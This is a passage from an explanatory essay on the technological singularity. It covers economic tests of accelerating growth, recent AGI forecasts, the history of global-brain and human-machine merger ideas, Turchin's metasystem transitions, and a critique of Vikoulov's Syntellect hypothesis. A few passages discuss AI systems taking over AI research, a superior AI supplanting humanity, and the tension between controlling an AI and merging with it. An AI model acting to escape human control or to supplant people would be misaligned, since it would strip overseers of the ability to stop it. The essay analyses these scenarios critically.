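The growth rate rises exponentially, which gives a double exponential like Kurzweil's. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed labour force and *A* rising by 10% a year, growth exceeded the range of Nordhaus's chart after about 70 years. Wages also rose steeply, even though almost all income went to the owners of capital.

Nordhaus compared six predictions of the model with American data up to about 2015.

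| What should happen before a singularity | Result | Time until singularity |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution is above 1 | Unclear | – |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | – |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | About 100 years |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | – |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes | More than 100 years |
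| Industries outside computing show hidden productivity gains | No | – |

The result of the information capital test must be stronger today. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together made about $155 billion in capital investments in 2022, and are forecast to make about $755 billion in 2026. Capital's share of income changes more slowly. In Nordhaus's data it was rising by about half a percentage point a year from near 40%, so on that trend it would now be about 45%. In his model, the acceleration becomes obvious only when the share passes 80%. No large economy is growing at close to 20% a year, so by his definition the singularity has not arrived.

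These tests suit some versions of the hypothesis better than others. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* describes Kurzweil as expecting technical improvement to speed up income growth on the way to the singularity, so flat productivity growth counts against his account. It is much weaker evidence against Vinge's hard takeoff, which might give no warning in national statistics. An intelligence explosion confined to AI laboratories could run for some time before it affected output per worker in farming or hospitals. In the discussion under *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one reader also objected that Nordhaus relies on a fairly small amount of data from a short period.

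### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts differ by decades, largely because forecasters mean different things by human-level AI. In July 2026, the forecast date on the site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass a few tests of language, school mathematics and video-game play. The date for a fuller "general AI", which must also be able to assemble a model car from instructions, was October 2032.

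The Forecasting Research Institute uses an even stricter standard, asking when AI will outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. In its spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI had reached that level. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records. The institute has warned that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

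The AI Futures Project focuses mainly on AI research itself. Its scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI systems taking over that research during 2027. In April 2026 its forecasters estimated that the time horizon METR measures was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. According to thezvi, METR's findings at Anthropic put events several months ahead of the scenario, whereas Naam thinks progress on real research tasks is falling further behind it. They disagree partly about which data to use, since one relies on benchmark scores and the other on work inside companies.

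Kurzweil's date of 2029 could therefore look a year late, three years early or two decades early, depending on the definition. His bet with Kapor gives the clearest test. If no computer has passed under its rules by the end of 2029, his prediction will have failed, whatever happens in 2033. A pass would not be enough to confirm the broader claim of human-level AI, because a machine might converse like a person and still lack a researcher's judgement. If METR's staff still found no AI-designed test useful in 2029, it would be hard to argue that AI had reached human level.

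Vinge's prediction is harder to prove wrong, because a superhuman machine, a superhuman network or a superhuman team of people and computers would fulfil it. It would count against him if none of these clearly surpassed the best people in practically every field by the end of 2030. Missing that date by a little would do little damage to his reasoning, since he said only that he would be surprised if it happened later. The damage would be greater if AI had by then been doing most AI research for years and progress had still slowed.

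## Where does the idea of a merged human–machine intelligence come from?

Vinge's forecast would also come true if a network of people and computers became superhuman. Writers imagined minds of this kind long before computers existed. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen traces the idea to three older ones: that a society is a living organism, that people could gather all their knowledge in one store, and that individual minds could unite in a higher one. In the 1960s, American researchers began to join people to computers for practical reasons. Turchin then proposed a theory of how such unions form, meant to cover everything from cells to civilisations.

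### Society as an organism

People have compared societies to bodies at least since Aristotle. According to legend, the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa calmed a revolt of the common people by telling them that the hands should not rebel against the other organs, because the whole body would die. The British philosopher Herbert Spencer developed the comparison systematically in his *Principles of Sociology*, published between 1876 and 1896. He wrote that societies and animals both become more complex as they grow, that their parts come to depend more on one another, and that the whole far outlives the parts.

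Spencer did not extend the comparison to the mind. An animal's feelings are concentrated in its nervous system, but in a society every member feels, and no separate organ feels on behalf of them all. He concluded that a society exists for the benefit of its members, and not the other way round. Heylighen notes that Spencer had no concept of a global information network, and so found nothing in society that resembled a brain. But a network alone would not answer Spencer, since the telephone system connects billions of people and, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing. Anyone who claims that a merged humanity would have interests of its own has to show that it would feel as well as think.

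Sociologists largely abandoned the comparison during the twentieth century. Marxists thought it hid conflicts within society and helped rulers resist change, as Agrippa's speech had done. Supporters of free markets disliked the picture of people as cells that serve a collective.

### A single store of knowledge

The French *Encyclopédie* of 1751–1772 spread the ideas of science and rational inquiry in a single work. By the end of the nineteenth century there was too much knowledge to fit in any set of volumes, so Paul Otlet, a Belgian who founded what we now call information science, designed a system of linked documents. In 1935 he imagined machinery that would record everything in the universe as it happened and let anyone call up a chosen part of it on a personal screen from an armchair. He also imagined a greater possibility, in which a person would be absorbed into an all-knowing being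 and would no longer need documents.

In 1938, H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date and anyone could consult. He expected it to give humanity a common purpose and lead to world peace. Wikipedia has come close to the encyclopaedia he described, but it has not brought world peace. Countries that agree on the facts can still have conflicting interests, for example when they both want water from the same river. Heylighen also considers Wikipedia far from an active brain, and people still have to make the decisions that its knowledge informs.

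### A higher mind

The French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin gave the idea a spiritual form. He held that evolution produces ever more complex and internally connected beings, and that consciousness rises with complexity. He expected the biosphere, the layer of living things around the Earth, to be followed by a "noosphere", a layer of thought and communication in which people would unite in a kind of super-consciousness. The Vatican suppressed his views, and his major works came out only after his death in 1955.

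In 1982 Peter Russell, a British physicist interested in Eastern religions, coined the phrase "global brain" for a simpler version of Teilhard's idea. He hoped that meditation would help people around the world work together more closely, and the German complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress later added the internet to the idea. Both argued that humanity might be approaching the size at which a mind appears, because the brain was thought to have about ten billion neurons and the world would soon have nearly as many people.

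Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy and points out that newer estimates give the brain about 100 billion neurons. The number would prove little anyway, since an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. In his view, none of these writers explains how and why a new level of organisation would emerge.

### Symbiosis and augmentation

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed something more modest than a merger of people and computers. His model was the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, which need each other to reproduce but remain separate organisms. He hoped that people and computers would soon be coupled so tightly that together they would "think as no human brain has ever thought".

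His evidence was a record he kept of his own work in 1957. About 85% of the time he regarded as thinking went on preparing to think, which meant searching for information, converting it and plotting graphs. Once, he spent several hours putting the results of six experiments on speech into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. In the partnership he proposed, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer did the routine work. By his figures, a computer that did all the preparation instantly would have let him do between six and seven times as much, without changing how he thought.

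Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He thought machines might well outdo the brain in most of its functions, and cited an Air Force estimate that machines would not do much militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. The partnership might last ten years or five hundred, but he believed that period would be the most creative in human history. He expected symbiosis to come before superior machines, whereas Turchin, and later Vikoulov, expected superior intelligence to take the form of symbiosis.

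Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later invented the computer mouse, published *Augmenting Human Intellect* in 1962. He argued that the ability to solve problems belongs to the whole system of a person, their language, tools and methods, and their training in using them. To show how much a tool matters, he tied a pencil to a brick and tested how well a person could write with it. He suggested that if writing had always been this awkward, people would have kept far fewer records, and commerce and government would have developed differently.

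Three decades before Vinge's essay, Engelbart was willing to call the result amplified intelligence, a phrase he took from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. He also proposed giving the better tools first to the researchers developing them, so that each improvement would help with the next. This is the feedback loop of Good's argument, except that people remain part of it.

### What is a metasystem transition?

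Licklider and Engelbart were designing partnerships and did not try to explain how separate parts become one being. Turchin tried to explain this in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), whose title pays tribute to Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*. He called the process a metasystem transition, in which several systems are integrated under a new level of control. He used "control" to mean that one system limits what another can do, usually by using a representation of that other system. In this sense, a parent controls a child by teaching it, and a thermostat controls a room by regulating its temperature.

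Parts that are brought together also need a new level of control. A thousand people in a field are a crowd, but if they form a committee that counts the food and assigns the work, they gain that control. They can still do most of what they did as a crowd, and the committee influences which of those things they do.

Turchin described the evolution of intelligence as a series of steps, each of which brings under control something that had been fixed or left to circumstances.

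| New level | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Position | An animal moves itself |
| Irritability | Motion | A hydra, a tiny water animal, shrinks into a ball when pricked |
| Reflex | Irritability | An ant follows complicated inborn programs |
| Association | Reflexes | A dog learns which action brings food |
| Thinking | Association | A person plans something they have never done |
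| Culture | Thinking | Language and science shape how people reason |

Turchin used the dog to explain what changes at the human level. Suppose a dog knows how to drag a bench and how to jump from a bench over a fence. If there is food behind the fence but the bench is somewhere else, the dog will not work out what to do unless someone has taught it the whole sequence. Dragging the bench has never earned it a reward, and it cannot join the two memories in its head. A person can rearrange associations formed by experience, and so can join the two memories and test the plan in imagination before moving anything. Turchin admitted that real dogs might be cleverer than his schematic one.

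Language made the step to culture possible. A man hiding near a cave who sees three enemies go in and two come out knows at once that one is left. If twenty go in and nineteen come out, he needs fingers or pebbles to do part of the counting outside his brain. Turchin thought language extended the brain in the same way, but for all members of a society together, so each generation could add to a shared model of the world.

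Turchin also explained why evolution should build in levels. Five parts can be arranged in a row in only 120 orders, few enough to test them all by trial and error. A hundred parts have about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, too many to test in the lifetime of the universe. But evolution can find a small arrangement that works, copy it, and then try arrangements of the copies. He added that once a new level of control exists, the units beneath it tend to multiply, as cells did after they began to cooperate in bodies.

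### The Cybernetic Manifesto

Turchin, a Soviet dissident who had emigrated to the United States, published *The Cybernetic Manifesto* with the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn in October 1989. Heylighen joined them in 1990 in the Principia Cybernetica Project, an attempt to develop a philosophy of this kind collaboratively over the internet.

The manifesto predicts that people will integrate in two dimensions, width and depth. In width, existing cultures will grow into a world society with a world government, and people will control the whole biosphere. In depth, individuals will connect their nervous systems directly and form "human super-beings". Either could happen without the other. A world government could rule people whose minds remained separate, and a dozen people could join their brains while the world was still divided into states. Four years later, in *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*,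 the three collaborators left open whether integration would produce an individual or a society.

According to the manifesto, people who integrate in depth will gain "cybernetic immortality". Turchin and Joslyn regarded a person as a way of organising matter, which might survive even if all the matter were replaced. *Cybernetic Immortality*, another page from the project, describes two ways to achieve this. One is uploading, and the other is for a computer to work with someone so closely that it can anticipate their every reaction and it becomes meaningless to separate the two. When the body dies, the computer "might carry on as if nothing had happened". The person's colleagues might notice no difference, but a computer that can predict someone's reactions is not obviously that person.

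Turchin and Joslyn also argued that death no longer serves a purpose. Natural selection works by trying out new bodies and requires old ones to die, but culture advances through the creativity of individual brains, some of which is lost with each death. They expected immortal people to keep changing until they differed from us as much as we differ from viruses. It is hard to say what the original person would have gained by then, as Vinge also recognized.

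They thought that probably only a small part of humanity would choose integration, since it had to be voluntary and the wish for immortality varies. The rest would live on as "human plankton". The integrated part would still control the universe, they argued, because a voyage to a distant star might take fifty generations, and mortals would never begin something whose reward they could not live to enjoy. This is too pessimistic, since people have begun cathedrals that took more than a century to finish.

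This prediction also weakens the promise that people will be free to choose whether to join. If those who stay out cannot compete with those who join, they face the same competitive pressure that Vinge expected to defeat any ban on AI.

Turchin and Joslyn described resolving the conflict between integration and freedom as the fundamental challenge for humanity. They believed that humanity would stop developing and perish if it refused to integrate, but that totalitarian integration would also be a dead end because the creative freedom of individuals drives cultural evolution. They hoped the two could be reconciled as they are in biology, where cells that join to form a body continue to metabolise and divide, and the life of the body arises through these activities. Free creation is the corresponding activity of a person, they reasoned, so a super-being would have to preserve it.

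The example supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. A body stays alive by preventing most of its cells from dividing freely and by making many of them die. A cell that escapes these limits can cause cancer. Turchin had already met this kind of objection when reviewers of his earlier political book accused him of wanting a new totalitarian order. The accusation astonished him, because the book attacked the Soviet system and the KGB had seized half of the manuscript. He replied that control need not involve compulsion. That is true by his definition of control, but it does not establish whether a super-being would use compulsion.

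Heylighen also noted that biologists consider transitions such as the one from single cells to bodies rare and difficult, because free riders can take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Since people are both selfish and cooperative, he concluded that humanity is not yet a superorganism. He and the social scientist Donald Campbell suggested that conformity could keep free riders in check. A free rider is typically a minority of one, and in a close group the majority pressures such people to follow its rules. The groups with the most cooperative rules then outcompete the others. But a person with a new idea is often a minority of one as well, so the same pressure could also stifle the creativity that the manifesto is meant to protect.

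### Does the theory predict the next transition?

In *Towards a Theory of Meta-System Transitions*, two of the theory's developers, Heylighen and Joslyn (1995), said that it could help people anticipate the next level of organisation. The AI researcher Alexey Potapov later used the theory to define the singularity itself. *Technological Singularity* (Potapov, 2018; reprinted in Logan and Braga's *AI and the Singularity*, 2020) doesn't tie the definition to any particular technology, so a singularity in his sense would still be possible if digital computers could never think.

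The theory has no timeline, so Potapov added one based on two regularities. Systems at a given level of control grow exponentially until the next transition. With each transition, the wait for the next one shrinks by a constant factor and the growth rate rises by a constant factor. As in hyperbolic growth, infinitely many transitions would then fit into a finite time. The singularity is the point at which this pattern has to end. Potapov expects growth to slow down eventually rather than become infinite, but only after control systems have become far more complex than any today.

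His evidence for the shrinking intervals comes mainly from Kurzweil's fifteen lists of milestones, so it shares their bias towards recent events.

Potapov also wanted the idea to be testable. He predicted that another transition will most likely happen within a certain period, that the complexity of the new metasystem will double in less than half a year, and that it will exceed the complexity of existing systems in a few decades. Two doublings a year would multiply complexity about a trillion times in twenty years. The prediction could turn out to be false, which counts in its favour, but he did not say how to measure complexity, so someone could choose a measure afterwards that makes it succeed or fail. The number of transistors on a chip is growing much too slowly to fit the prediction, while the length of task that AI systems can finish is growing fast enough.

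What counts as a transition is also unclear. Turchin included the joining of two hydrogen atoms into a molecule, and the invention of algebra, which turned the equations of arithmetic into objects that people could manipulate by rules. If events like these count, another transition is certain, so predicting one is uninformative. Counting only the great transitions requires deciding which those are, and the theory's own developers disagreed about whether human society qualifies. Heylighen argued in 1995 that social integration only constrains how people exchange thoughts and is not a new level of control. Turchin replied that society turns the thoughts of individuals into systems of thinking and passes these on to later generations. The manifesto also describes each transition as a creative act whose causes lie partly outside the existing system, which would make transitions even harder to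 predict.

The best defence is Turchin's own. He said that a law of evolution only separates what is possible from what is not, and does not determine what will happen. Similarly, nobody could have used natural selection to predict the giraffe, but Darwin accepted that a feature that had evolved solely for the good of another species would refute the theory. If the theory of metasystem transitions also rules something out, it does more than redescribe the past.

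Turchin considered it extremely unlikely that people would create independent machines that replaced them, because evolution builds on what it has already achieved rather than starting again. He expected combinations of people and machines instead. A superintelligence that took over with no human part would therefore count against his theory, although Good's argument allows for one. But Potapov, starting from the same theory as Turchin, asked whether the next metasystem might leave people behind because they were an inefficient way to implement it. He believed that AI on digital computers was the most likely route, because it would improve fastest. He also acknowledged that the theory does not specify what the next level will be made of. If he is right about this, Turchin's confidence that people will be part of that level rests on something other than the theory.

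## What does the Syntellect hypothesis claim?

Turchin expected people to be part of the next level of organisation. Vikoulov agrees and adds that it will be a single conscious mind. He is a Russian-born writer who moved to the United States in 1994 and has degrees in finance and economics. EcstadelicNET, the website of the publishing company he founded, describes him as a futurist, evolutionary cyberneticist and philosopher of mind.

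Vikoulov (2019), in *33 Crucial Terms Every Futurist, Transhumanist and Philosopher Should Know Going Forward*, defined the Syntellect as a unified mind of civilisation that includes every natural and artificial mind, joined through information networks. The name combines the Greek *syn*, "together", with "intellect". He hypothesises that a complex intelligent system becomes a conscious superorganism when the "intellectual synergy" of its parts reaches "threshold complexity". He calls this a phase transition, the physicists' term for an abrupt change in how matter is organised, such as water freezing. In a passage from his main book, reposted in Vikoulov (2021), he described human–machine civilisation as "on the verge" of this change.

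Vikoulov (2016), in *The Syntellect Emergence*, distinguishes a network, the Global Brain, from the mind he expects it to produce, the Global Mind or Syntellect. The Global Brain consists of billions of connected people, superintelligent machines and trillions of sensors. The Syntellect emerges from it later, when the whole civilisation will "feel like one nerve". The network could therefore become larger and more capable for years before it became aware of itself.

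### The five paradigms

In *The Syntellect Hypothesis*, Vikoulov divides the evolution of mind into five stages, which he calls paradigms. He later wrote a short book on each one.

| Paradigm | What happens |
|---|---|
| Noogenesis | Biological evolution produces brains |
| Technoculture | People make tools and spread ideas, which in turn shape their minds |
| The Cybernetic Singularity | People and AI become one self-aware mind |
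| Theogenesis | That mind expands through the universe and creates simulated universes |
| Universal mind | The universe itself becomes conscious |

The sequence resembles Kurzweil's six epochs, which also run from biology through technology to a merger and then out into the universe. Vikoulov places humanity near the end of the second paradigm. Few people dispute that brains and cultures evolved, but this is not evidence for the three stages that have yet to happen.

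The hypothesis combines forecasts about technology, a claim that a network can become conscious as a whole, and a theory about the nature of reality. Someone could accept any of these and reject the others. For example, billions of people might connect their brains to computers on the forecast dates yet remain separate minds.

### From smartphones to digital minds

Vikoulov expects people to replace smartphones and headsets with exocortices, external computing layers that would work as parts of their brains. Live Forever Club's *Alex Vikoulov summarises his Syntellect Hypothesis* (2020) describes the exocortex as a third, artificial hemisphere that communicates with the two biological ones. Artificial parts would then replace a person's neurons a few at a time, until the mind no longer depended on the brain.

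In *Self Transcendence Mind Uploading and Digital Immortality*, Vikoulov calls this "mind migration" and thinks it would be seamless because the Global Brain, through people's AI assistants, would by then know them better than they know themselves. But predicting someone's reactions is not the same as being that person, an objection that also applies to the similar idea from the Principia Cybernetica Project. After migrating, people would be what Vikoulov calls infomorphs, digital minds that can share knowledge and experiences instantly.

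His dates come from several texts:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| By 2030 | AI reaches human level, and the first people upload their minds |
| About 2035 | Gradual replacement of neurons could make uploading possible |
| About 2045 | The Syntellect emerges |
| By mid-century | Billions of people move their minds to computers |

Vikoulov attributes the forecasts for 2030 to "some futurists" and says the 2045 date depends on the exponential trend in information technology continuing. The forecasts for 2035 and mid-century come from an older essay in Vikoulov's archive for November 2016.

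The dates are not fully consistent. One text puts the first uploads in 2030, and the other puts them around 2035. Live Forever Club also reports that he expects each migration to take decades. If the method became available in 2035 and took at least twenty years, nobody could finish before 2055.

Replacing 100 billion neurons in twenty years would mean replacing about 160 every second, each with thousands of connections to other cells. Vikoulov expects the process to be more or less non-invasive after some trial and error, but anything that replaces a neuron deep in the brain must first reach it. The same problem applies to Kurzweil's nanobots.

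These forecasts are the easiest part of the hypothesis to test. Evidence would support them if a patient kept their memories and skills after doctors replaced part of the cortex with artificial cells, or if healthy people began to rely on exocortices as they now rely on phones. Nobody had uploaded a human mind by late 2026, and if 2030 passes without an upload, the earliest forecast will have failed. But a missed date would be little evidence against the claim about consciousness, because the hypothesis sets no date for the threshold.

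### The Cybernetic Singularity and the "AI Singularity"

Vikoulov (2021) contrasts the Cybernetic Singularity with an "AI Singularity", in which *Homo sapiens* quickly gives way to a superior mind, like "a senescent parent". In the Cybernetic Singularity, people become part of that mind. He recommends betting on this outcome because he considers it the surest path to immortality and "engineered godhood". The appeal of these rewards does not make the merger more likely.

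Vikoulov's glossary dates human-level AI to about fifteen years before the Syntellect. During those years, machines could improve without anyone altering a human brain, so an AI Singularity could happen before the merger. Potapov has a similar worry, that the next metasystem might leave people behind. Vikoulov would need to explain why the merger would keep pace with improvements in AI.

Vikoulov also uses the term "Cybernetic Singularity" inconsistently. Elsewhere he gives it as his own name for the coming intelligence explosion, which others call the technological singularity. If every intelligence explosion counts as a Cybernetic Singularity, the AI Singularity is one form of it rather than an alternative.

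The contrast also depends on a boundary between humans and AI, but Vikoulov's synopsis urges people to abandon "carbon chauvinism" and the mindset of "us vs. them". *Artificial and Hybrid Superintelligence as a New Kingdom of Life* (Vikoulov, 2025) describes advanced AI as the beginning of a new kingdom of life, based on information instead of carbon molecules. If AI systems are our descendants, a world they inherit might seem less like a disaster. Yet Vikoulov still prefers the outcome in which people survive as part of the new mind.

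Vikoulov's glossary contains one proposal for making AI safe, the "AGI Naturalization Protocol". He would train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for human-level AI, by having it live through simulated human lives so that it acquired ethics and civilised manners. This may help, but people who have lived real human lives sometimes become tyrants, so it would not guarantee good values.

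In February 2026 his company released *SUPERALIGNMENT*, a book about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue goals that people want. EcstadelicNET lists three strategies: ethical-emotional, control-based and merge-based alignment. Judging by their names, these would involve AI sharing human values and feelings, people restricting what AI can do, and people joining with AI. The company describes the strategies as converging, with the Syntellect as a possible result of "conscious design and moral foresight".

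The book therefore makes merging one of several safety methods, and gives people a larger part in bringing about the Syntellect than the original hypothesis, in which the mind simply emerges once the network is complex enough. But control and merging may conflict, because controlling an AI requires someone outside it who can stop it, and people who have merged with it are no longer outside.

### When would a network become a mind?

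Water's freezing threshold is easy to test. A thermometer shows the temperature, anyone can see whether ice has formed, and the change happens at 0°C under normal pressure. To test Vikoulov's threshold the same way, researchers would need a quantity that rises beforehand, a separate sign that the network has become self-aware, and the value at which that sign should appear. His definition contains none of these, so if no Syntellect has appeared by 2045, or by 2145, he could reply that the network is not yet complex enough.

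The quantity could be how well connected the parts are. Networks do have thresholds of this kind. Suppose that a very large number of people are linked at random, with an average of *c* links each. The share of them in the largest connected group, *S*, then satisfies this equation:

*S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*)

If *c* is 1 or less, the only solution is zero, so even the largest group contains a negligible share of the population. The largest group contains about 18% of everyone at 1.1 links each, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2, so a small increase in links makes it much larger. Real friendships and computer networks are not random. But the telephone network joined most of the world long ago, and there is no sign that it became a mind, so connection alone is not enough to produce one.

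"Synergy" suggests a different quantity, what the parts can do together but not separately, which can also be measured. For example, a staircase light may have a switch at each end, and flipping either switch turns the light on or off. Seeing only one switch provides no information about whether the light is on, while seeing both provides the one bit needed to know. The switches are perfectly synergetic in this sense, but nobody thinks they are conscious. Vikoulov would have to say which kind of synergy matters and how much of it is needed.

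Russell and Mayer-Kress's older argument did set a numerical threshold, the brain's count of about 100 billion neurons, although Heylighen found the analogy coarse. Whether the Global Brain reaches that threshold depends on what is counted. People alone will probably never be numerous enough, but if Vikoulov's trillions of sensors also count, the Global Brain would pass it more than ten times over.

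Mayer-Kress also required communication between the parts to be fast and intense enough, and thought the internet might make it so. This is a better condition, since ten billion people who never spoke to one another would be nothing like a brain. But it also needs a numerical threshold, and a reason to believe that the threshold for neurons applies to people, because the two communicate so differently. A neuron passes on simple signals in thousandths of a second, while a person may take a week to answer a letter but can explain a whole theory in the reply.

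Choosing a sign of self-awareness is harder than choosing the quantity. If the network announced that it was conscious, that would prove little, because an ordinary chatbot trained on Vikoulov's books could write the same message. Silence would also be inconclusive. Heylighen quotes a passage in which Edgar Allan Poe imagined the Earth as a vast sentient being that knows as little of us as we know of the tiny creatures in our brains, and that we take for lifeless matter. If the Syntellect could be like that, people might be part of it without ever finding out.

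Researchers could test the hypothesis by choosing a measure and trying it first on human brains, which lose awareness under anaesthesia and regain it afterwards. If the measure reliably distinguished these states, they could publish a threshold in advance and then apply the measure to networks. If a network passed the threshold but its behaviour could be explained without a single self-aware mind, that would count against the hypothesis.

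In January 2026, on the book's seventh anniversary, Vikoulov wrote that the Syntellect now seemed like "a working hypothesis under active experimental validation". He cited AI that takes part in people's thinking and the growth of collective intelligence, but did not name an experiment. Both developments support his expectation that people and machines would work together more closely. They don't show whether the combination is conscious, because someone who thinks the network will never feel anything would also expect them.

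### Digital physics and simulated universes

The rest of the hypothesis concerns what reality is. Vikoulov relies on digital physics, the view that the universe ultimately consists of information, with matter and energy as secondary. He expects the Syntellect to create simulated universes whose inhabitants are self-aware and have free will, and thinks our own universe probably began in a similar way. He also holds that consciousness is fundamental. According to EcstadelicNET, he thinks individual minds emerge, while the universal mind is always present.

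Most of these claims would be hard to settle by observation. A rock would fall at the same speed whether it was made of information or matter, so measuring its fall could not show which view is right. If physicists discovered a smallest possible length, that would fit digital physics, but it would not show that anyone had designed the universe or that a mind underlies it.

Vikoulov's "Chrysalis Conjecture" is slightly easier to check against evidence. He offers it as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no other civilisations although the galaxy seems to have had plenty of time to produce them. He suggests that advanced civilisations may all end up in virtual worlds of their own design. That would explain why we see none, but so would there being no others. Finding an old civilisation that had spread across many stars and stayed in the physical universe would be evidence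 against the conjecture.

The metaphysics also changes what the threshold means. If consciousness is everywhere from the start, crossing the threshold gives existing consciousness a new structure rather than creating it. A materialist could still accept the threshold claim by treating awareness as something that sufficiently complex systems produce.

Vikoulov also believes that past causes push evolution along while an unseen attractor pulls it towards a final state of greatest complexity, which Teilhard called the Omega Point. Such a pull would not guarantee humanity a place in that final state, since a universe of machines without people could become just as complex. The idea therefore gives no extra reason to expect the Cybernetic Singularity instead of the AI Singularity.

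### What is new, and who has reviewed it?

Much of the hypothesis comes from earlier writers. Vikoulov took both the Omega Point and the noosphere from Teilhard, and he treats the noosphere as another name for the Syntellect. He calls the step from Global Brain to global mind a "meta-system transition", which is Turchin's term, and "cybernetic immortality" was already in Turchin and Joslyn's manifesto. His Global Brain is close to the network of people and technology that Heylighen describes. Kurzweil also gives the date of 2045 and writes about connecting brains to the cloud.

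Other writers described similar mergers before Vikoulov. As Heylighen recounts, the futurist Jerome Glenn proposed in 1989 that technology and human consciousness would merge into a continuum, and the biologist Gregory Stock described a global superorganism of people and machines, "Metaman", in 1993. Vikoulov's main addition is to combine the global brain, uploading, a threshold for self-awareness and simulated universes in one story, using many terms of his own.

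Vikoulov left out some of the work Heylighen had thought necessary. Heylighen reviewed earlier authors who expected a higher consciousness to emerge and found that they seemed to be thinking wishfully, as though more communication would be enough. He asked for concrete mechanisms, including one that stops free riders from exploiting everyone else. Vikoulov's glossary has an entry for "coopetition", a mixture of cooperation and competition, but it does not explain what would keep the competition from breaking up the whole.

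The work appears to have had little independent scrutiny. EcstadelicNET lists Vikoulov's own company, Ecstadelic Media Group, as the publisher of his books. EcstadelicNET (2019) announced a hardcover edition from Barnes & Noble Press, a self-publishing service. The announcement called the book "The Book of the Year" and cited its place in Amazon's charts of new releases on phenomenology and the physics of time. Such charts reflect sales in small categories and are not evidence that the hypothesis is true.

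The praise comes largely from people who share Vikoulov's outlook or work with him. Zoltan Istvan, who founded the U.S. Transhumanist Party, endorsed the main book, as did the futurist John Smart. Antonin Tuynman wrote its foreword and called it a masterpiece in Lifeboat Foundation's *Masterpiece*. Vikoulov's company also publishes Tuynman's books, with forewords by Vikoulov. A favourable review by the neopagan writer Oberon Zell appeared on EcstadelicNET itself.

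It is unclear whether any academic journal has reviewed the hypothesis. Vikoulov wrote in an article for the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, that he preferred a "bookish" style to an overly scholarly one, and that academic papers might follow. He self-published his claims, so no referee had to approve them first. That does not make them false, but a referee would probably have asked how to measure the threshold.

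## Would superhuman intelligence arise in one machine or in the whole network?

Like Vikoulov, Heylighen argued for a networked mind, but he did so in an academic journal. *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), one of the commentaries on Chalmers's paper, argued that superhuman intelligence could emerge only in a network of people, computers and other technology. Chalmers counted Heylighen among seven "wholehearted" sceptics, although Heylighen did expect a superhuman intelligence and doubted only that a separate AI would achieve it.

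### Heylighen's case against a separate AI

Heylighen's title refers to a thought experiment in which scientists keep a brain alive in a tank. He thought an AI that improved itself inside a computer would be just as cut off from the world. In his view, intelligence grows out of a rich exchange with the world, in which an animal acts, senses the effect and adjusts. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball without calculating where it will land, by running so that she keeps seeing it at the same angle. A program without a body can't use that method and has to work from descriptions.

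A separate AI would also lack values. Animals have needs, such as food and safety, that make some results matter more to them than others. A program that only tries to become more intelligent has no such basis for choosing which problems to work on. Heylighen saw this as another reason why self-improvement would level off instead of accelerating.

He also argued that any advance that helps one machine helps the network more. The network can use the same better algorithm or faster chip, and it already has billions of people with their instruments and records. His example was web search. A search engine's answers come from pages that people wrote, and other people chose which of those pages to link to. Google's original method treated each link as a vote, and gave more weight to links from pages that were well linked. The engine does fast calculations on millions of these human choices, so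 better software gets more out of all of them.

This last argument is nearly true by definition, because a network that contains the best AI can do at least whatever that AI can do. But it doesn't follow that the other parts contribute anything. A village where the world chess champion lives can beat any other village at chess, even if the champion's neighbours contribute nothing. Heylighen needs the stronger claim that people would still add something that the best machine could not do as well alone.

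Chalmers answered that engineers could build in whatever was missing. They could give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings. This might take more computing, but he thought his argument would otherwise still hold. He likewise argued that if values require a rich environment, an AI in such an environment can have them.

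Chalmers's reply addresses the objection to an isolated AI, but it also concedes a point to Heylighen. If an AI has to develop among other intelligent systems, the first of these will probably be people, so the AI would start out inside Heylighen's network. The dispute would then be about whether it could later do without the rest of the network.

### What language models changed

If Heylighen was right, a program without a body should have remained poor at most things that people do with common sense. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, learned mainly from text, yet they now write, translate and program, and can finish some research tasks on their own. This counts against his forecast, because much of what he thought required rich contact with the physical world turned out not to require it.

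But his account partly explains how LLMs managed it. People with bodies had already explored the world and written down what they found. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) emphasises that people who learn a vocabulary also learn the categories it carries, and can combine them in new ways. A model trained on text gets the same benefit. Vasilaki (2025), in *In Dialogue with Intelligence*, treats LLMs as a form of collective human knowledge that dialogue draws out. Gregory Stock, who wrote about the superorganism "Metaman" in 1993, took a similar view in the conference talk *Large Language Models* (Stock and Stock, 2023), where he presented LLMs as conduits through which individuals can draw on a global mind.

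Even a model's values come from people. Companies ask people to compare the model's answers, then train it towards the ones those people prefer. This gives the model something like a sense of what matters, although it has never been hungry or afraid.

But learning from people does not make a machine permanently part of a group with them. A doctor learned most of what she knows from people she never met, but we don't say that those people are treating her patients. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* makes the related point that human intelligence also depends on the work of countless other minds. If that dependence meant a machine could not be a separate intelligence, then a person could not be one either.

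A better test is whether the machine still needs people after it has learned. A search engine does, because its results would soon be out of date if everyone stopped writing. An LLM needs them less. Its information about current events would gradually become outdated, but it could still solve an algebra problem years later.

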